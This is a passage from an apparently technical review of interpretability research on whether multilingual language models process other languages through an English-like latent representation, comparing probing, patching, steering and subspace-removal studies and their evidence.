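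Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching on three newer models and found that a default towards English takes effect one layer before the content of the answer does. This suggests that choosing English and choosing the content are at least partly separate steps.

The disagreement extends to reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranks the correct answer to a maths problem. The ranking improved in broadly the same way for other languages as for English, which they take as a sign of an English-centred pathway. But the answers are usually numerals, which look the same in most languages, so a calculation not done in any particular language would produce the same match.

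In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that models think in English, noting that models sometimes do better on a task in another language than in English. That would be surprising if every question had to pass through English, although a task could also be easier in the other language for unrelated reasons.

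### Models that learned less English

If English readouts come from English training text, a model trained on a different mixture of languages should give different readouts. Zhong and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama-2 with eight models that specialise in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Four began as English-centred models and then received further training, mostly in the language they specialise in. The other four learned from a more even mixture from the start.

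When Llama-2 answered fill-in-the-blank questions in Japanese, the words read from its middle layers were English. They were a mix of English and Japanese in Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and mostly Japanese in LLM-jp-3, which was trained on roughly equal amounts of both languages. The French and Arabic results are harder to interpret because some of the answers counted as English are also French words, and the researchers couldn't check the Arabic translations by hand.

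When LLM-jp-3 was asked to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), its intermediate layers decoded to the Japanese 準備. The latent language was neither the input language, the output language, nor English. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models in general think in English. It fits a simpler rule, in which the readout is in whichever well-learned language is closest to the task.

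Zhong and colleagues also varied the input language while keeping the output language the same. When the input language was closer to Japanese, the Japanese-specialised models gave Japanese words more probability in the earlier intermediate layers. Later layers depended more on the output language. Because the output language was fixed, it can't explain the difference in the earlier layers. This is evidence from the logit lens itself that the input language persists into those layers.

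Part of the effect may come from shared characters, though. The team chose words that Chinese and Japanese write differently, but some pairs still share a character, such as 原则 and 原則 ("principle"). A model could raise the probability of the Japanese word partly by copying characters from a Chinese prompt.

The latent language can come with cultural assumptions. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's intermediate layers favoured September, as in the United States, before the last layers changed the answer to April. LLM-jp did not favour September first. That is only one question, but the later version used 49 questions about "our country" and again found that Llama-2 first favoured the American answer. Such a bias would affect the content of the reasoning,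 but it would come from the training text, not the language of the question.

### Three methods on the same hidden states

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (September 2026), Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut asked whether different methods give consistent results about the latent language. They compared the raw logit lens with two alternatives, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

One alternative was the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to the hidden state before the model's output step:

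$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_j h_j + b_j)\big)$$

For each layer $j$, training fits the matrix $A_j$ and the vector $b_j$ so that the result is as close as possible to the last layer's output. The training text came from the web and covered all 27 languages.

The other alternative ignores the vocabulary. For each language and layer, it fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud, with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$) to hidden states from up to 100 prompts in that language. It then calculates how likely a new hidden state is to belong to each cloud:

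$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{N(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k N(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

The clouds together form a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). The researchers fit each cloud to text in a known language, so the GMM is a trained classifier for the input language, much like the probes in other studies.

Some tests repeated the translation, copying and fill-in-the-blank tasks from earlier work. The more informative ones used ordinary text, including 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. The team took hidden states from around the middle of each question. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from each layer's predictions and ran a language identifier on them. The continuations could therefore be in any language and use any words, not just translations of one expected answer.

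On these questions, the raw logit lens gave English a large share of the probability. The tuned lens and the GMM mostly favoured the language of the question, even though all three methods used the same hidden states. The raw lens and the GMM differed most clearly between 50% and 75% of the way through models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. In Apertus-8B, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both methods gave English little weight. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and often uses data that is less multilingual, made little difference.

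The tuned lens can't show that the English phase is an illusion, because it is trained to match the last layer. If the last layer predicts Chinese, training favors a correction that turns an English readout into a Chinese one. In the example with invented numbers, the state $(2, 0.2)$ reads as "flower" with 94% probability. A tuned lens could learn to multiply the language component by 7.5, which gives $(2, 1.5)$ and a 99% probability for 花. The middle layer's readout would then reflect the last layer's language. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, fearing that it would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

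Still, the tuned lens applies the same $A_j$ and $b_j$ to every prompt, so it can produce Hindi for Hindi questions and French for French ones only if their hidden states differ. Its results are therefore good evidence that the middle layers contain recoverable information about language. They don't show whether this information is about the language of the question or that of the coming text, because the two were the same in these tests.

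The GMM has the opposite weakness. It can assign a hidden state to French because the state resembles others from French text, even if its most likely continuations are English words. A hidden state in Llama-3.1 can have both properties at the same layer.

### OLMo-2 and Apertus during training

In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mainly on English, the GMM confidently assigned hidden states to a single language at nearly every layer. In Apertus-8B, its confidence stayed low through the early and middle layers and rose only in the late ones. When it misidentified the language in Apertus, it nearly always assigned a language other than English.

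Bayazit and colleagues read this as evidence that languages stay separate in OLMo-2 and mix more in Apertus. Apertus may still retain the input language, because a GMM with at most 100 prompts per language can miss a signal that a classifier with thousands of examples would find. The version they used also treats the directions of variation as independent. As with the nearest-neighbour results from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the safer conclusion is that language accounts for a smaller share of the differences between hidden states.

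The developers of both models published checkpoints, so the team repeated the comparison at ten points in training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens, using parallel sentences in 21 languages. In OLMo-2, the GMM was confident from the first checkpoint onward, while the logit lens became more confident over the first 20% to 30% of training. The GMM rarely assigned a wrong language a probability of 60% or more. The logit lens made this error more often, and the error slowly became more frequent during training, as one would expect if the output vocabulary kept an English bias that the arrangement of hidden states didn't share.

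In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. By the end, each method assigned about 90% of the probability in the late layers to its top language. In both models, most of the changes happened in the late layers, not the middle ones.

The two methods seldom identified the same leading language at any point in training, and they agreed least often in Apertus. In Apertus's late layers, they must often have assigned high confidence to different languages, and in those cases at most one could have identified the language of the prompt. A latent language can't be observed directly, so Bayazit and colleagues can't determine which method better describes the model's internal computation. But the language of the prompt is known, so each method's accuracy at identifying it can be measured.

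## Changing or removing the language signal

A method that always identifies the language of the prompt correctly still wouldn't show whether the model uses that information. Suppose the hidden states for the French and Hindi versions of a question differ along some direction at layer 20, and the model answers the two versions differently. The difference in hidden states might cause the different answers, or an earlier step might cause both differences. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the hidden state at layer 20 and run the remaining layers.

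### Swapping the language and the concept

Activation patching makes such a change by copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on the smallest Llama-2, with translation prompts like the one for "fleur". One version of the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on a source prompt that translates German into Italian and ends with the German word for "book" and an open quotation mark. Record the final token's hidden state after each layer.
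2. Run the model on a target prompt that translates French into Chinese and ends with the French word for "lemon".
3. After layer $j$ of the second run, replace the final token's hidden state with the one from layer $j$ of the first run, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. See which word the model predicts, and repeat for every $j$.

Without the replacement, the model predicts the Chinese for "lemon". With it, the result depends on the layer (Dumas and colleagues number them 0 to 31):

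| Layer of the replacement | Predicted word | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone* | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro* | Book | Italian |

At layer 14, the copied state already specifies Italian as the language of the answer, but it doesn't yet contain the concept of a book. The later layers take the concept from the French word for "lemon" in the target prompt, so the model writes the Italian word for "lemon". A few layers later, the copied state contains both the language and the concept. This pattern is an average over 200 pairs of prompts, and the stages overlap slightly.

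Both changes happen in the middle layers, so this is direct evidence that those layers hold a language signal that the model uses. But the signal concerns the language of the answer. The source and target prompts also had different input languages, German and French, but the experiment can't detect whether the copied state recorded either of them, because the model would write *limone* in any case.

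The order of the stages may also depend on the task. Qian and Scherrer found that a default towards English takes effect just before the content does, which is consistent with language being set first. But Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of how models recall facts found the opposite order.

### Averaging a concept over languages

The swaps leave two possibilities. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language, or it might have a German version of the concept and a procedure for turning German versions into Italian ones.

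To find out, Dumas and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the word being translated, rather than those of the final token, from layer $j$ onwards. With a single source prompt, the model wrote "book" in Chinese if the replacement began by layer 15. They then averaged the hidden states from five source prompts, each with a different input language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and a different output language. The correct Chinese word became more probable than with one source prompt, whereas averaging should have garbled the concept if each concept were inseparable from its language. The same happened in five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

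This is good evidence for shared concepts. It isn't evidence that the input language has gone, and the formula that Dumas and colleagues use to explain the result actually includes it. If each hidden state is a concept vector $z_C$ plus a vector $z_{\ell_i}$ for its input language, the average of $k$ of them is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

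Averaging preserves the concept. If the five language vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average has length $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, so the language part shrinks by more than half.

That could explain the gain, which would mean the language part had been interfering slightly. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, which suggests the improvement comes from mixing languages. But the words also differ in meaning across languages. German *Schloss* can mean a castle or a lock, while Spanish *castillo* means only a castle, so an average of the two should lean towards the castle. Dumas and colleagues think averaging works something like a majority vote.

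They tested only simple concepts, and they say that a concept like *Waldeinsamkeit*, the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

### Steering Spanish text with English words

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that the middle layers work like a hub where text in different languages, computer code, images and sounds share one space. They tested four text models, including BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They found that English sentences and their Chinese translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

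They also subtracted the middle-layer hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good", scaled the difference, and added it at the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text for Llama-3 to continue. This English vector shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as well as a vector made from Spanish or Chinese words, and did little harm to fluency or relevance. Schut and colleagues had found English vectors more effective than others, but they were steering towards topics rather than sentiment.

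In another experiment, Llama-3 and Llama-2 completed sums like "4=1+3". Wu and colleagues used English number words to make a vector meant to turn the 3 into a 2. When they applied the vector at high strength, the models usually wrote 2 and then added "+1", which made the sum correct. In some settings this happened more than 90% of the time. The vector therefore changed the calculation and not just one digit.

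These experiments show that models use the shared space. They say very little about the input language, because the subtraction cancels it. If "Good" is a meaning $g$ plus an English component $e$, and "Bad" is $b$ plus the same component, then

$$(g + e) - (b + e) = g - b$$

Spanish words would produce the same vector however large their Spanish component was. An English vector can therefore work on Spanish text even if that text's hidden states contain a lot of information about Spanish.

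### Shared and language-specific features in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the language signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and tested their explanations by altering the same features in the original model.

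One set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found they could change the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. They used six times the features' normal strength, though the switch began to work at about four times in all three languages. When they replaced features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language.

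The language features are active on the final token in the first few layers. Some respond to an open quotation mark in French text or to the beginning of a French document. Replacing the language features with those for another language changed the language of the answer, but the model still gave an antonym of "small".

The model had to infer which language to answer in from the prompt, so it does use information about its input language. But the intervention was in the early layers and affected the answer's wording. The conclusion could not have differed, because the opposite of "small" is "large" in all three languages.

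Across translations of whole paragraphs, active features overlapped most in the middle layers, and more in Haiku than in a smaller model. But the shared features for "large" tended to have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so such clear circuits may not be typical.

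### Neurons, dimensions and steering vectors

Other studies search for the parts of a model tied to one language and then adjust them. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes two earlier methods that adjust neurons. Kojima and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their average activity predicts the language of a sentence, then replaced the activity of the chosen neurons. Tang and colleagues picked neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few languages and turned them on or off. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* instead steered several models towards the desired language by adjusting particular dimensions of the representation.

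In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features. By changing one feature at one layer, they switched the output language in up to 90% of cases while largely preserving the meaning, with the best results in the middle to late layers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, changing a small set of features near the end of the model similarly suppressed one language and substituted another.

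Lopo and colleagues took language vectors from the layer where the hidden states of translations are most alike. Language accounts for a smaller share of the differences between hidden states there, but the researchers could still use the vectors to control the model's output language.

Steering shows that adding a signal is enough to change the output language, but not that the model normally relies on that signal. It may also leave information about the input language intact. For example, a vector for Chinese could make the late layers produce Chinese while the hidden states still encode that the question was in French. Testing whether a model needs a signal requires removing it.

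### Subtracting a language subspace

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced AlterRep, a precursor of the removal experiments, to study grammar in BERT, an early language model. Researchers use linear classifiers to find the directions that carry a property, then move a hidden state along them to change the property's value and check which words the model predicts. *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023) applied the method to language identity, using classifiers that distinguish one language's tokens from another's.

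Removal needs the same first step. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together contain the differences between languages. The edited hidden state is

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

$V^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along each language direction, and multiplying by $V$ turns those measurements back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from $h$. For example, if $h = (5, 2, 1)$ and the only language direction is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, then $h$ extends $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ units along it. Subtracting $2 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(5, 0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component in that direction.

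Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, added a strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h - \lambda VV^\top h$$

They ran maths problems in 11 languages through each model, averaged the final token's hidden states for each language, and found the main directions, at most ten, in which those averages differ. In their main experiments, they reduced the language component in the middle layers with a $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.4, and strengthened it in the higher layers by up to the same amount so that the model would still answer in the right language.

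At a strength of 0.4, each edit leaves 60% of the language component in place. In fact it destroys no information at all, because one can undo it exactly:

$$h = h' + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,VV^\top h'$$

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as removing language, but at these settings it only weakens the language signal. A linear probe could compensate by using larger weights in the language directions.

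### Whether reasoning improved

Zhao and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, including several versions of Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. They took the idea from the same kind of brain research as Fedorenko's, and expected models to reason better with less interference from language. Average accuracy did rise in all ten models on all three tasks:

| Task | Languages | Gain in percentage points, depending on the model |
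|---|---:|---:|
| School maths problems (MGSM) | 11 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Deciding what a word refers to (XWinograd) | 5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Knowledge questions (M-MMLU) | 8 | 0.5 to 4.0 |

They also varied the strength of the intervention in three of the models. On the maths problems, accuracy tended to rise as they removed more of the language component and fall as they amplified it, most steeply in QwQ-32B. Removal helped in most early and middle layers but did harm in the late ones, where the models needed the component to produce fluent text in the right language.

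The answer to a maths problem is a number, so a change in accuracy can't be just a change of wording. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning and language are separable, and perhaps they are after the intervention. But if turning down the language signal improves the answers, the signal was affecting them in the unedited model. Taken at face value, the result supports the claim that the input language influences reasoning, though the influence looks like interference rather than a different way of doing arithmetic in each language.

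There is reason for some caution about this result. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so when one model doubled its Swahili score from 3.2% to 6.4%, it solved 16 problems instead of 8. The unedited 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 59.6% on the Japanese problems in one of the paper's comparisons and 56.0% in another, a larger difference than most of the gains from editing.

Zhao and colleagues also chose the strengths by trying a range of values and keeping the best, and don't mention using separate problems for this. If 25 settings had no real effect and their average scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still beat the unedited model by about one point on average. The mean gain on the maths problems was 1.7 points. Picking the best setting can't explain why accuracy rose steadily with the strength of the edit, so some of the effect is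 probably real, but it may be smaller than reported.

The size of the gains in English is also hard to explain if the method works by removing interference from other languages. Zhao and colleagues report that the edit moves other languages towards English and leaves English hidden states almost unchanged. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 improved from 73% to 78% on the English version of XWinograd, close to its average gain of 5.9 points over all five languages. On the maths problems, the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 gained more in English (5.6 points) than on average (3.5).

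### Moving hidden states towards English

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested the push towards English directly. They gave three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. The models answered with a letter, so they needed no information about which language to write in. The experiment is therefore one of the closest so far to a test of the input language alone.

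For each language $m$, the steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states of the prompt's last token in English and in that language, over 50 parallel questions:

$$v_{m \to \text{en}} = \text{average of } \big[h(q_{\text{en}}) - h(q_m)\big]$$

Lim and colleagues added this vector, multiplied by a number $\gamma$, to the last token of new questions. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy peaked when $\gamma$ was between 2 and 3, and the answers became more like those the model gives in English. A negative $\gamma$ made the answers less like the English ones and reduced accuracy considerably. Steering worked best in the middle layers.

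The best values of $\gamma$ are surprisingly high. A value of 1 should move the language's average hidden state exactly onto the English average, and a value of 2 moves it just as far past. The later layers can still attend to the unedited tokens of the question, so a large $\gamma$ may be necessary to counteract them. The vector may also contain more than language. Models usually do better in English, so the average difference may include whatever distinguishes questions the model handles well from those it handles poorly. A large $\gamma$ might then help for reasons largely unrelated to English.

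Larger models gained less. Lim and colleagues suggest that these models had less room to improve, or that a simple shift is too crude for their more complicated hidden states. They also found that the larger models' hidden states group more by language in the middle layers, and think these models have enough capacity to store knowledge separately in several languages.

In Qwen 2.5 32B, steering towards English appeared to make the model's answers on two of the tasks more consistent with its English answers but somewhat less accurate. This is more informative than a gain in accuracy would have been, because a model that gets better at Hindi questions will automatically agree more with its own English answers, most of which are correct. If agreement rises while accuracy falls, steering must be transferring something else, such as the model's preferences or mistakes in English. That would be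 evidence that the signal affects the content of the answers.

### Whether the language signal explains the effects

If even a partial edit changes the model's answers, the model must depend on something in the edited directions. Incomplete removal is a problem mainly when the answers stay the same, because the signal may survive in other tokens, or in a more complicated form that linear methods like projection miss. The 2021 AlterRep study gives a similar warning about linear methods, because most components of the networks they edit are non-linear.

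Accuracy dropped when Lim and colleagues reversed their vector, but this doesn't show much by itself, because the change may have damaged the model. Damage is a less likely explanation for the gain in accuracy when they applied the vector in the other direction. The contrast shows that the direction matters, at least in small models, but it can't show that the important part of the vector is language.

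The gains may come from moving hidden states towards English rather than from reducing language information. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, strong removal of the language signal made models drift into English. For Thai, the share of QwQ-32B's responses in the language of the question fell from 90% to below 40%, while accuracy rose by more than ten points. A model would be expected to do better when it writes out its reasoning in its best language. The main experiments limit this problem by restoring the signal in the late layers, but hidden states in the middle layers may still move towards English.

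*Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capability of LLMs and LVLMs through Representation Engineering* (2025) deliberately moves the hidden states of other languages towards English. It adds one set of vectors to do this before the model reasons, and another to move the states back before the model writes its answer. But resembling English may not be the best aim for every language. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compared written reasoning in ten languages and found that most of the features it measured correlated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied across languages and in some it reversed. The study did not change anything inside the models.

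Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues compare their edits with random ones. The obvious control is to choose the same number of random directions and remove them with the same $\lambda$. That would be too gentle. In a hidden state with $d$ numbers, a random set of $r$ directions contains on average only

$$\frac{r}{d}$$

of the squared length. For ten directions out of 4,096, that is 0.24%, and the language directions probably contain much more, because the method chose them for their large differences. A fair control would scale up the random change until it is as long as the real one, or remove directions along which hidden states vary just as much but languages don't differ.

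If accuracy rose with the language edit but not with this control, the gain would be specific to the language directions. The experimenter would still have to test whether it came from weakening the original language signal or from adding an English one, for example by moving Hindi hidden states towards German instead. If that improved accuracy by the same amount, it would be evidence against a special role for English. A gain only with English would suggest that the model was relying on its strongest language.

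## The same question asked in different languages

Language models often do worse on a translated question than on the English original. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in eight languages on the same 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages. The model got 80.3% right in English, 72.0% in French and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai. A language signal in the middle layers might contribute to the gap, but so might bad translations or a shortage of Hindi training text. Most studies change several of these factors at once.

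### Right answers in the wrong language

*LinguaMap* gave Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B separate scores for answering correctly and for answering in the intended language. It used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), MGSM (school maths) and XQuAD (finding an answer in a passage). Some prompts were in one language throughout. Others had English instructions followed by a question in another language, such as Hindi, and the model was still meant to answer in the language of the question.

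| Test | Instructions | Qwen: intended language | Qwen: task score | BLOOM: intended language | BLOOM: task score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | Same as question | 45.2% | 51.8 | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| MMLU | English | 8.4% | 60.5 | 29.5% | 22.3 |
| MGSM | Same as question | 65.6% | 66.6 | 34.0% | 0.7 |
| MGSM | English | 6.8% | 57.0 | 18.4% | 0.4 |
| XQuAD | Same as question | 81.1% | 55.5 | 98.3% | 4.2 |
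| XQuAD | English | 11.0% | 52.7 | 71.2% | 6.6 |

Qwen's typical failure was a right answer in the wrong language. With English instructions, it solved 57.0% of the maths problems but used the intended language only 6.8% of the time, so at least 50.2% of its responses must have been correct but in the wrong language. "Failure" is a slightly harsh word for this, since someone who writes instructions in English may well want an English answer. BLOOM tended to give wrong answers in the right language, most clearly on XQuAD, where it nearly always used the right language but almost never found the answer.

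The rows of the table may not be fully comparable. The averages supposedly include English, which alone should add about 33 points to a three-language average for using the intended language. But Qwen's average on MGSM with English instructions was 6.8%, so the rows with English instructions seem to leave English out. If the other rows include it, some of the apparent drop in Qwen's maths score could come from excluding its best language.

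*LinguaMap* then trained only Qwen's last two layers to answer in the language of the question. On maths problems with English instructions, the model's use of the intended language rose from 6.8% to 98.6%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so the hidden states reaching the last two layers must already have contained information about the question's language. Yet for prompts of this kind, the logit lens had shown English dominating right to the end of the model. This is some of the best evidence that hidden states can contain usable information about another language even when the logit lens shows mostly English.

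Accuracy on those problems also rose, from 57.0% to 84.6%. The training examples included written reasoning, which may have helped, but a gain that large from training two late layers suggests that many of the earlier errors weren't failures to understand the question.

Models that write out long reasoning also have trouble answering in the language of the question, especially on harder problems. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think answered the easiest Chinese maths problems in Chinese 77.6% of the time, but this fell to 13.9% at the next difficulty level.

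### Copying English hidden states into failed questions

Ravisankar and colleagues asked whether a model fails on a translated question because its hidden states differ from those for the English version. Their measure, the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), gives each question a score of 0 or 1. They append each possible answer to the passage, in both languages, and compare the hidden states of the last token. The question scores 1 if every passage-answer pair is closer to its own translation than to a translation with a different answer.

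A stricter variant also requires each version to be closer to its translation than to the text in its own language with a different answer. This is a demanding test of whether meaning affects the hidden state more than language does, because the two Hindi texts, for example, differ only in their endings. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of a set of Hindi stories passed the basic test and 64.9% passed the strict one. So for most of these stories, changing the ending moved the hidden state further than changing the language did.

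The researchers then took questions that the model got right in English and compared those it also got right in another language with those it got wrong in that language. Alignment was higher for questions it got right in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, 8 of them statistically significant. The comparisons are far from independent because they apply three measures to the same 11 sets of questions, but the direction is consistent.

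To test causation, they copied hidden states from the English run into the run that had failed. On 148 Italian questions, copying the next-to-last token's state at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Some of these corrections could come from copying a tendency to answer with a particular letter, such as "B", so they also tried states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. The correction rate was 41.2 percentage points higher with states from the matching question than with these controls.

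The middle layers in the English run must therefore hold something about the question that those in the Italian run lack. It may not be a signal that the language is English, because the copied state also carries everything the model computed about the passage. Copying a state from a Spanish run that answered correctly would help to separate these two explanations. Another useful test would be to copy Italian states into English runs for the questions that the model answered correctly only in Italian.

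In other cases the model fails even though its middle layers seem to work. Ramos Fernandez (2026), in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Olmo 3 7B, trained almost entirely on English, did best in English and very badly in Japanese. Yet linear probes could recover the relation between the Japanese sentences from its middle and later layers, and they did much better than on a control task. A wrong answer in Japanese is therefore weak evidence of wrong reasoning in the middle layers, though the probe results don't prove that Olmo had computed the right answers.

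A trace of the input language may not always hinder a model. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) found that hidden states largely reproduce the family tree of the Indo-European languages, and that models whose hidden states better reflect similarities between languages do better on a multilingual inference test. This is only a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that reflecting these similarities improves performance.

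### Does a steady latent language help?

Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, expected models to do better when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. They tried to disrupt it in Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3 by adding long passages about the culture and history of a country, in English, Japanese or Chinese, before translation tasks and questions about particular countries. Their score for a language $v$ is

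$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{l \in S_v} w_l\, \mathrm{KL}_{l,l+1}}{\sum_{l \in S_v} w_l}, \qquad w_l = P_l(v) + P_{l+1}(v)$$

$P_l(v)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to language $v$ at layer $l$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{l,l+1}$ measures how much the predicted words change between layer $l$ and the next. $S_v$ is the set of layers where another language leads at the next layer. The model's overall score is the lowest of the languages' scores, and a lower score is supposed to mean a steadier latent language.

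Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary for good performance. If consistency helped, higher inconsistency scores would go with lower accuracy. For questions about countries, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.97 to +0.98, depending on the model and the languages.

That is probably true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Each correlation is based on only five lengths of added text. When Gemma 3 answered English questions after English passages, its score rounded to 0.02 at every length, while its accuracy fell from 29% to 12%. The correlation of 0.98 therefore depends on tiny differences in the score. Qwen2.5 got practically none of the Japanese questions right, so nothing could correlate with its accuracy there.

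Another problem is that the score, a weighted average of how much the predictions change, can be low for a language that never leads. If one language leads at every layer, which should count as perfect consistency, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Changing only the language of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, usually in English unless something leads them to use another language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, separately varied the language of the problem and that of the working. For example, to make a model reason in Swahili, they started its working with the Swahili for "I will start thinking in Swahili. First," and let the model continue.

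Qwen3-4B solved 53.6% of medium-difficulty maths problems when both the problem and the reasoning were in English. It solved 29.2%, or 24 points fewer, when the problems were in Swahili or Telugu and the reasoning was in English. It solved only 2.0%, or 52 points fewer, when the problems were in English and the reasoning was in Swahili or Telugu. For better-resourced languages such as French and Chinese, reasoning in the language instead of English lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

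The team also broke down English solutions into their essential steps and checked which steps appeared in the models' reasoning. Non-English reasoning often skipped steps or put them in the wrong order. In one Swahili example, the model calculated tax on the original price instead of the discounted one, then got stuck in a loop. GPT-5.4 did the checking and may be less reliable at reading Swahili, but the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on these checks.

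The penalty for reasoning in the question's language varies a lot by task. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), it was much larger on difficult science questions than on school maths. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a study by Tam and colleagues in which models that had to reason in the input language did worse on reasoning-heavy tasks but better on questions about culture.

The effect of reasoning in the question's language also varies by model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared asking models to reason in that language, which mostly failed, with starting the reasoning for them in it. On Swahili general-knowledge questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 48% to 24% when it reasoned in Swahili. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 68% to 79% in Spanish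 and from 65% to 75% in Hindi.

### Swapping the written reasoning

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a maths problem in one language, inserted the reasoning it had written for the same problem in another, and asked for the final answer. Accuracy on Telugu problems rose from 38% with Telugu reasoning to 87% with Chinese reasoning. On Chinese problems, Telugu reasoning lowered accuracy from 87% to 40%. The model's answer mostly followed the inserted reasoning, whatever the language of the problem.

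The researchers then translated the reasoning into English before inserting it. They report that this usually helped with both Swahili and Telugu reasoning, but their figures support this only for Swahili. Averaged over the 11 problem languages, accuracy rose by about 1.6 points with Swahili reasoning and fell by about 3 with Telugu. Both changes are small compared with the 49-point gap between Telugu and Chinese reasoning on the Telugu problems. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the reasoning steps themselves, and translating them afterwards can't fix it.

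The language of the problem made some difference even when the reasoning was identical. With Chinese reasoning, the model got 88% of the problems right in Russian, 84% in Spanish and 74% in both German and French. Models are trained on plenty of German and French text, and the model did well in Spanish, so the lower scores seem more likely to come from a quirk of the prompts or of how the researchers extracted the answers than from the model doing arithmetic differently in those languages.

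The model may also not rely on identical text equally in every language. When the team changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave that wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English, 43% in German and 60% in Swahili. In English, it may often have worked out the answer by other means.

### Judgements without a correct answer

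Differences in accuracy can mean that a model is worse at a language. Questions about attitudes at least partly avoid this problem. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT psychological questionnaires and tasks in Chinese and English, then repeated the comparison with Baidu's ERNIE. The responses in Chinese were more "interdependent" (emphasising relationships over the individual) and more "holistic" (emphasising context over separate objects). Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute how robust these differences are.

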